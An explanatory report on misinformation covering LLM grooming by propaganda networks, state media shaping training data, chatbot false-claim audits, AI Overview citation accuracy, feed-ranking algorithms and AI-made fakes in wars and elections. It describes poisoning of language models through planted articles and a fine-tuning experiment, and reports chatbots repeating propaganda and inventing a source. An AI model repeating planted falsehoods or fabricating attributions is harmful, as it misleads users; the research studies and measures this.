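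Good sources are hardest to find when a claim is invented. Journalists don't report on events that never happened, and fact-checks take time, so at first the only pages that mention the claim may be the ones spreading it. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of a Russian state media report that a Danish pilot and instructor named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military denied that it had any such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

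### Planting propaganda for chatbots to find

Propagandists can try to fill data voids, a tactic known as LLM grooming. They may hope that developers will train models on their articles, or that chatbots will find the articles when searching the web. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda for Russia, told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

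In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, and they repeated the claims a third of the time. In May, the chatbots either repeated the network's claims or gave no answer 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The developers of one language model removed the network's sites from its training data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). But blocking sites has limits, because the same stories appear elsewhere. Sadeghi reports that some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the claims from other Russian sources.

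Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to check for random variation. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support disinformation.

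Nearly all of the 34 answers were to narrow questions about details mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that a lack of good sources explains these cases better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Their results are good evidence that few people are likely to come across this propaganda by accident, but they don't rule out grooming. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would choose topics that nobody else covers, so Pravda links would appear mostly in answers to obscure questions under either explanation. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially. They also asked only 13 questions, all on a single day.

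*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The test found only two Pravda links in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but 18% of the answers cited some Russian state-linked source. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Citing such a source doesn't necessarily make an answer false, since an answer can cite a government's website to explain that government's position.

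The evidence for influence through training data is stronger when the source is a state that controls its own media. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, traced the process in China:

1. They searched CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched state-coordinated media. That was about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia.
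2. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from these media. The models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they had seen the text in training.
3. They trained an open model, Llama 2, on as few as 6,400 of these documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, it then gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.
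4. They compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in two languages. In a blind evaluation, nine raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

Only the experiment with Llama 2 shows cause and effect directly, and that model is old. The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies would prove the claim alone. A favourable answer can also be accurate. But the results suggest that a government can influence foreign chatbots without targeting them, by filling its own country's internet with approved news.

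### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, it asks a neutral question about whether the claim is true, a leading question worded as if it were true, and a malicious question meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Testing ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as more of them gained web search. The last column below excludes declined questions.

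| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim debunked | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Among questions that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling. The share of all questions that received a correct debunk also rose, from 51% to 65%. For every 100 questions, the chatbots gave 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers, so users were better off only if a debunk does more than about 1.2 times as much good as a false answer does harm, each compared with no answer.

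The figures are also less precise than they look. If all 300 answers were independent, the margin of error around 35% would be:

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 300) = 0.054, or about 5 percentage points

But those answers cover only ten distinct claims (Euronews, 2025). If one claim is unusually convincing, most of the chatbots may repeat it. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to about 14 points, nearly as large as the whole rise over the year.

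The monthly results vary widely. The rate fell by eight points from June to July 2025, then rose by 15 in August. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the rate fell because July had fewer breaking news events, and so fewer new falsehoods that fact-checkers had not yet addressed. The trend also depends on the starting month. In June 2024, two months before the 18% result, Sadeghi (2024) reported that chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation in a third of answers, although that audit used only claims from one network of fake news sites.

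Results for individual chatbots are even less reliable because each one answers only 30 questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Inflection's chatbot had the highest false-claim rate in August 2025, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. A year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every claim, according to The Decoder. Claude's rate stayed at 10%, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%.

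Critics object that leading and malicious questions are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that real users include people with firm opinions and propagandists. That is true, but it doesn't mean they ask two-thirds of all questions. In unpublished figures given to the German broadcaster DW, the chatbots were wrong about 16% of the time when questions were neutral or leading, which suggests that malicious questions account for much of the headline rate. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, though this doesn't make its results wrong.

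NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. The public summary of the next audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no overall rate. In July 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported a rate of 24% in English, but only for pro-China claims and without the malicious questions.

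### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's false-claim rate of 25% should be compared with the rate for search engines, because people who don't ask a chatbot may find the same falsehood by searching. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by the American broadcaster NPR in July 2026, made this comparison. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025, then wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

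NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots' answers met this standard about three-quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results.

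To compare AI answers with search results, NPR used a looser standard. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. This standard was generous to the search engines, because a page with one accurate link passed even if most users would have clicked on another.

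Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the false stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the story, while DuckDuckGo's results were in between.

Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that such questions are "rare". DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about rare questions is fair, because the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users read falsehoods, but the products can still be compared because they all got the same questions. The point about context is weaker. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

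The experiment used only 15 distinct stories, all of them state propaganda in English. Still, it supports the idea that a shortage of reliable sources is a large part of the problem, because Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR that his newer research found more inaccurate AI answers where reliable sources were few and questionable ones plentiful. He also found that a model's answers could improve greatly once fact-checks entered its training data.

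Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published articles on those claims.

### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google says that more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, so even a low error rate could affect many of them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used an AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each claim against the pages that the overview cited:

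| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported clearly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagreed | 1.4% |

The 11.0% of claims without proper support are not all false. Some may have come from social media pages that the researchers did not collect. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, so some claims about the weather may have been supported when they were made. The contradicted claims are more worrying. For example, one said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but a cited page said it would only loop around it.

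In the same study, nearly 95% of health claims had support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result. They gave Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and, after correcting for errors by their checking software, estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. One overview contained advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages included that advice.

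The difference may come from the questions. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used detailed questions that averaged 44 words. The two teams also used different checking software. High-risk questions were the most likely to get an overview with no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

Good citations did not make the advice more accurate in Agnoli's study. The researchers had an AI model grade the overviews against lists of points written by doctors. On questions where the doctors had warned against a specific inaccurate or harmful statement, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. That figure covers only those questions, so it isn't the share of all health overviews that are dangerous.

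Users rarely catch such errors by checking the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Errors in ordinary news answers

Chatbots also make mistakes on news questions that don't involve hoaxes. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was missing or misleading sources (31% of answers), and 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

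Many of the answers counted in the 45% figure may have been factually correct with a bad citation, although the figure is often quoted as an error rate. The 20% figure is closer to a measure of misinformation. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but the two studies can't be compared directly.

Results were much better in Stanford's multiple-choice test from February 2026, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time. Choosing an answer is easier than writing one, though, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the options. Political questions may also be harder. The company Forum AI studied four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer with one wrong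 date would count towards that figure, so it isn't comparable with a false-claim rate.

### Is the rate still rising?

The false-claim rate probably rose between 2024 and 2025 because chatbots began answering questions they used to decline. That change can't raise the rate much further, since the share of unanswered questions in NewsGuard's audit can't fall below zero. The rate was lower in January 2026 than in August 2025, but each audit tested only ten claims, so the drop could easily be chance. The audits can't show acceleration because there is no published August 2026 result to provide a third yearly reading.

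The total number of false answers could still be growing quickly. If people asked three times as many questions about false claims while the rate of false answers fell from 35% to 28%, chatbots would repeat 2.4 times as many falsehoods. Google's AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. Going by NPR's results, that growth is more worrying where AI summaries replace a page of search links than where chatbots do.

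## Do recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods further than the truth?

Recommendation algorithms can spread a false post further than an accurate one because they rank posts by how people are likely to react, not by whether they are true, but it is much less certain that they usually do. On five of six large platforms, accounts that repeatedly post false claims get more reactions per follower than credible accounts, but the cause could be their audiences rather than the algorithm. Experiments that can separate these two causes have found different results on different platforms. In 2020, the algorithms of Facebook and Instagram showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. In 2023, X's algorithm demoted posts from news organisations and promoted posts from political activists.

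### How a feed is ranked

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the 2023 version works:

1. The system collects about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows.
2. A simple model narrows them down.
3. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to reply to, repost or like each remaining post, along with several other reactions.
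4. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

Leaving out the other reactions, the formula is:

score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like

Suppose the system has to rank two posts about a new vaccine, one accurate and one false:

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
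| Accurate | 2% | 3% | 12% | 0.36 |
| False | 4% | 4% | 8% | 0.62 |

The false post ranks first, although people would react to it slightly less often overall. The formula has no term for truth, and it counts a reply of "this is wrong" as much as a reply of "thank you". Such replies may be common. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that clashed with a user's own values were more likely to get into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts that annoy them, which the algorithm treats as interest.

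In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5. If the other two weights in the example stayed the same, the false post would still score higher, at 0.28 to 0.19. The new version makes about 60 predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It also lowers the score of a post that the user seems likely to report. This gives little protection against a convincing falsehood, because people who believe a post have no reason to report it.

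Real posts from unreliable sites tend to differ from the example, which only shows what is possible under the formula. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, Li and Gao found that replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, and 46% for posts linking to mainstream news. A high weight on replies should therefore help mainstream news on average. When the researchers halved that weight in a simulation of X's feed, the low-credibility posts gained slightly. The weights X adopted in 2026 made no significant difference.

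Li and Gao blame the formula's use of addition, which lets likes and reposts make up for missing replies. They simulated a rule that marks a post down if it seems unlikely to draw replies or quotes. Even the strictest version cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by only about 8%, so the use of addition seems to explain a small part of those posts' reach.

In the same data, posts linking to low-credibility sites also got only about a third as many views on average as posts linking to mainstream news, so falsehoods from these sites were probably not reaching more people per post. However, the labels apply to whole sites rather than individual claims, and they cover only about 2% of the posts collected.

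### More reactions per follower

Mainstream outlets have far more followers, so a fair comparison has to adjust for audience size. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) makes this adjustment for six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The non-profit and its partners took measurements in spring 2025 and again in October. They counted an account as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts, and as high-credibility if it shared almost only credible information. A third group fitted neither description and often posted opinion.

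The table shows the average number of likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers in October:

| Platform | High-credibility | Low-credibility | Neither | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| X | 1.3 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 9 |
| Facebook | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 3 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27.0 | 38.2 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

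I calculated the last column from the averages. Science Feedback's own ratios are slightly higher for X (10), Facebook (9) and Instagram (4).

The choice of accounts could have inflated these ratios. Part of the sample was the accounts with the most views that month, and an account with few followers makes that list only if its posts do unusually well. Low-credibility accounts had fewer followers on every platform. But a separate list that fact-checkers drew up before the first measurement gave consistent results, and the gap generally remained when Science Feedback compared accounts of similar size.

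The gap is probably real, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it. People might react more to alarming claims in any feed, and small accounts that spread them may have unusually devoted followers. Falsehood may also be only part of the explanation. On X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, accounts in the "neither" column got even more reactions per follower than the low-credibility ones, so posts with strong opinions may do well there whether or not they are false. The evidence that misleading content in particular gets more reactions is stronger on YouTube and Facebook, where low-credibility accounts outperformed both other groups.

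A high rate of reactions per follower also doesn't necessarily mean more reactions in total. On X, high-credibility accounts averaged about 1 million followers and low-credibility accounts 115,000. Multiplying average followers by the average rate gives roughly 1,300 reactions per post for high-credibility accounts and 1,400 for low-credibility ones. On TikTok, the same rough calculation gives about 11,000 for high-credibility accounts and 3,000 for low-credibility ones.

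### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested the effect of its algorithms by randomly assigning some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithmic feed. This suggests that Meta's algorithms were reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources.

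The chronological feed also made people use the platforms less. People who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those who switched spent 37% more, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Switching had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

Critics reasonably object that the two results may not apply to ordinary months. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment, and the published study did not report them. If those changes reduced misinformation, the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less of it than usual.

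A newer experiment suggests another reason for the lack of any effect on attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, worked without the company's help and tested the switch in both directions. They paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. A browser extension recorded what some of them would see in each feed:

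| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

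Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of the control group. These accounts stay in a user's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiment could not have detected most of the algorithm's influence, because its participants had already used the algorithm for years.

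Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently to new content. Only 24% of the participants had been using that feed, which they had to select themselves. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits didn't remove the difference, but personality could still play a role.

The experiment is strong evidence that X's algorithm influenced opinions, but much weaker evidence about whether it spread falsehoods. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account rather than accuracy, and activists' posts can be accurate. Even so, the algorithm showed people less than half as many posts from news organisations, which makes them less likely to see a correction.

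### Changing the order of posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed but used a browser extension to change exposure to posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A language model identified these posts. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved them down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

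Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported feeling less angry and sad, but this effect had disappeared by the end of the study.

The effects are small, but the experiment lasted only a week and most participants noticed no difference in their feeds. Moving the posts had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to show fewer hostile political posts without losing users' attention, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. The researchers did not try to identify false posts, so these findings may not apply to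 them.

### Paying people for views

Platforms that pay creators by the number of views give people a reason to make false content. Suppose a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views and a typical video gets 500 views, earning 50 cents. A video that costs $20 to make loses money, but one made with AI for 10 cents earns a profit of 40 cents, and a thousand of them earn $400. The profit is the same whether or not the videos are accurate, unless the platform refuses to pay for falsehoods.

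Science Feedback says some creator programmes reward highly viewed content whatever its quality. It looked for signs of advertising income among accounts large and active enough to qualify. On YouTube, 83 of 103 low-credibility channels (81%) seemed to be earning money, compared with 100 of 111 high-credibility ones (90%). On Facebook, the figures were 11 of 51 (22%) and 73 of 144 (51%). YouTube's rules therefore seem to exclude few low-credibility channels, while Facebook's may exclude more.

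These figures don't show how much the accounts earned, or whether the false posts themselves brought in money. Science Feedback asked the platforms for this information in January 2026 and had received no reply when it published its report. TikTok, where about a quarter of the false posts in the sample contained AI-made images or video, provided no usable data on which accounts earn money. Payment is a plausible motive for mass-producing such videos, but there is no good estimate of how many were made for that reason.

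X's published code limits what one account can gain by posting constantly. JOPR explains that an author's second post in a user's feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. A producer can avoid this penalty by spreading videos over many accounts, which is easy when software makes the videos.

In early 2025 several platforms, though not LinkedIn, withdrew from some of their commitments under an EU code to stop disinformation from earning money. Some also reduced their fact-checking programmes. Since July 2025 EU regulators have been able to use the code as a benchmark to judge whether large platforms comply with the law.

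### Is amplification increasing?

The clearest sign of an increase comes from X, where the ratio between low- and high-credibility accounts rose from about 4 in spring 2025 to about 10 in October, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. On YouTube, it rose from about 8.5 to 11. Low-credibility accounts on X were also gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility ones. On most other platforms, the two groups' growth did not differ significantly.

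But the ratio measures reactions, and the list of most-viewed accounts was new each time. Science Feedback also had fact-checkers rate a random sample of posts on topics such as health and the war in Ukraine. This measure is closer to what people see, because a post with twice as many views was twice as likely to be sampled. The share of false or misleading posts rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, but stayed at about 11% on X. If X's algorithm had begun to promote false posts much more, that share should probably have risen too.

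These shares don't apply to everything on the platforms, because half of the search terms often or mainly appear in misleading posts. Two measurements are also too few to show acceleration.

Published code is not much help in tracking amplification over time either. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, and the model whose predictions those weights multiply changes too. To measure a trend directly, researchers would have to run the same experiment at three or more dates, comparing ranked and chronological feeds on one platform. The existing experiments can't be combined into such a series because they tested different platforms and measured different outcomes.

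Even results from three dates might show a false trend. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated switching from X's ranked feed to a chronological one, month by month. The switch increased engagement in about a third of the months, so the result of a short experiment may depend on when it takes place.

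## How much false content is made with AI, and what has it changed?

A growing minority of the false content that people catch is made with AI. AI-made content accounted for about 7% of the misleading posts that X users corrected in 2023 and 2024, and it was the subject of 11% to 20% of the articles that European fact-checkers published each month from October 2025 to June 2026. Real pictures with false captions are still much more common than AI-made pictures. There is little evidence that AI fakes have changed the result of an election, but they have made it easier for people to dismiss real footage as fake, which happened during the Iran war.

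### AI-made posts on X

X lets users write corrections, called Community Notes, for misleading posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if people with different views rate it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers the 82,076 posts that received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. Based on the notes, a language model identified 6,024 of these posts, or 7.3%, as having AI-made content.

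| | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an image | 54% | 43% |
| Contain a video | 33% | 26% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Hard to believe | 77% | 62% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |

The AI-made posts got 40% more views on average. They were 7.3% of the posts and, by my calculation, got about 10% of the 168 billion views. The advantage in views fell to 12% after the researchers adjusted for topic, media type, account size and several other factors. With the same adjustments, AI-made posts got 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

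The study is weaker evidence of whether anyone believed the posts. A language model rated how believable they were, and it had information showing that X users had already found every one misleading. A very convincing fake might never get a note, or might get one that doesn't mention AI. Note writers can sometimes spot an AI-made picture, but they would rarely know that AI had written a text, such as the articles on DC Weekly. So the true share of misleading posts made with AI is probably higher than 7.3%.

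*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used notes up to January 2026, including ones that never became visible, but kept only those that mentioned an image or video. Of the misleading images in these notes, 16% were made with AI and 60% were real images in a misleading context. For videos, the shares were 13% and 76%.

Leaving out text posts explains only a little of the gap between the two studies, because AI made only about 9% of the posts with images in Drolsbach's data. Chrysidis and colleagues also covered an extra year and left out posts whose notes didn't mention the image.

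Their yearly counts of AI-made images were 1,524 in 2023, 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Growth slowed, with the yearly increase falling from 2,298 to 1,698. But the 2023 figure is probably too low, because X introduced notes for images only in May of that year and the researchers couldn't retrieve posts that had since disappeared. If the true 2023 figure was about 40% higher, the two increases were about equal. For videos, Chrysidis and colleagues report faster growth in recent months, with jumps after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

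### What fact-checkers count

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, asks more than 30 fact-checking organisations each month how many articles they published and on which subjects. Baird, Zhang and colleagues reviewed these reports for the British government in *False and Misleading Information* (2026). AI-made falsehoods first appeared in the reports in March 2023 and have featured in 97% of the months since. That figure is a poor measure of quantity, because a single story is enough for a month to count.

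The share of articles about AI-made content is more informative. It was 10% in July 2025, and EDMO (2025) reported a record 12% in October. The record rose to 16% in December, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), and then to 20% in January.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI-made content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
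| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

Fact-checkers wrote the same number of articles about AI-made content in June and October, but the share of such articles rose by three percentage points because fact-checkers wrote fewer articles overall. The participating organisations also change from month to month.

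The share was 10% in July 2025, 12% in October, 20% in January 2026 and 14% in April, so it easily meets the test for acceleration if the series ends in January, but not if it ends in April. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the share fell in April because there were fewer big events and OpenAI had decided to discontinue its Sora video app. The share rose again in June, from 11% to 15%, probably because of the men's football World Cup. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) describes a trend of AI-made videos that sexualised women in the crowd, some of them made for money, as well as fabricated scenes about Muslims and migrants.

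These counts can't show whether AI has increased the total amount of false content. Fact-checkers have limited staff, so their output would stay roughly the same even if falsehoods doubled. They also choose what to check, and may pick a striking fake video over a misleading statistic. A rising AI share could mean that AI is adding falsehoods, or that people who used to recycle old photographs now generate new images instead.

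### AI in foreign influence operations

A widely repeated figure on AI propaganda comes from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. EEAS (2026) detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, of which 147 (27%) involved AI. In 2024 it found 41 incidents involving AI, about 8% of the 505 covered in its previous report, so the share more than tripled.

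However, the total number of incidents rose by only 7%. That suggests AI is mostly being used in operations that would have happened anyway, although it could also mean that the EU's analysts can't investigate many more than 500 cases a year. "Involved AI" is also a broad category that includes cloned voices and invented videos, but also the use of software to rephrase or translate an article.

Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the report's foreword that AI use in these incidents has "increased exponentially", but two yearly figures can't show exponential growth. The EEAS also warns that its sample is selective and doesn't represent all foreign manipulation. For example, 88% of the recorded items were on X, partly because data are easier to get there than on other platforms.

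The report's evidence on impact is much less dramatic than its evidence on growth. Much of the AI-made material was poor, and few real users engaged with it. Two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, made videos that an average viewer could easily recognise as fake. The operators seem to value a constant flow of content more than precision. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that monitors online debate, considers coordinated campaigns a persistent threat but warns against overestimating them, because there are few. However, readers found DC Weekly just as credible after it switched to AI, so AI-made material isn't always poor.

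### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, supporters of both sides were spreading old pictures, AI-made combat scenes and video game footage passed off as missile strikes, according to AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026). Fact-checkers exposed an AI video of a skyscraper exploding in Bahrain by pointing to distorted human limbs and vehicles that merged into each other (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). Governments also took part. By 6 March, NewsGuard had found 18 false claims about the war from Iran, according to Euronews.

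EDMO (2026) called the flood of AI videos "unprecedented". In March, 665 of the 1,690 articles (39%) in EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) were about the war. Only 338 articles that month dealt with AI-made content on any subject. Even if all 338 were about the war, the other 327 war articles (49%) were about falsehoods made without AI. AI added to the confusion, but old footage and invented claims would have caused a lot of it anyway.

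It is much harder to say how many people saw the fakes, because EDMO uses fact-checkers' reports, not views, to list the most widespread stories. Its figures also don't show whether the fakes changed anyone's opinion of the war. The war's share of fact-checks fell to 11% in April as the media turned to other subjects.

The best-documented effect is that people dismiss real evidence as AI-made. Rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and when Israel published real videos of him, people claimed that AI had made them. This was one of the four most widespread false stories in the EU that month. Manara Magazine (2026) describes the same reaction to real footage of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

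Chatbots made matters worse by misidentifying images. When users asked Grok, X's chatbot, about real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, it wrongly said the footage came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also mistook images of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a Spanish festival. Errors like the one about Minab can help people deny that civilians died. *Iran's Information War* (Factnameh, 2026) found an active trend on Persian-language social media of using conspiracy theories to play down the war's human cost, though it doesn't attribute this to chatbots.

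### Elections since 2023

Baird and colleagues say that AI content influenced the 2023 elections in Slovakia and Poland. Two days before the Slovak election, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but the timing doesn't show that the recording caused the loss, since many other things happened in those two days. Baird and colleagues also find that causal links between false information and harm are generally hard to prove.

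EDMO found that false stories during Hungary's April 2026 election mostly supported the governing party, Fidesz. They included deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI-made picture of a huge crowd supporting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Magyar won, so the false stories weren't enough to win Fidesz the election, though it might have lost by more without them.

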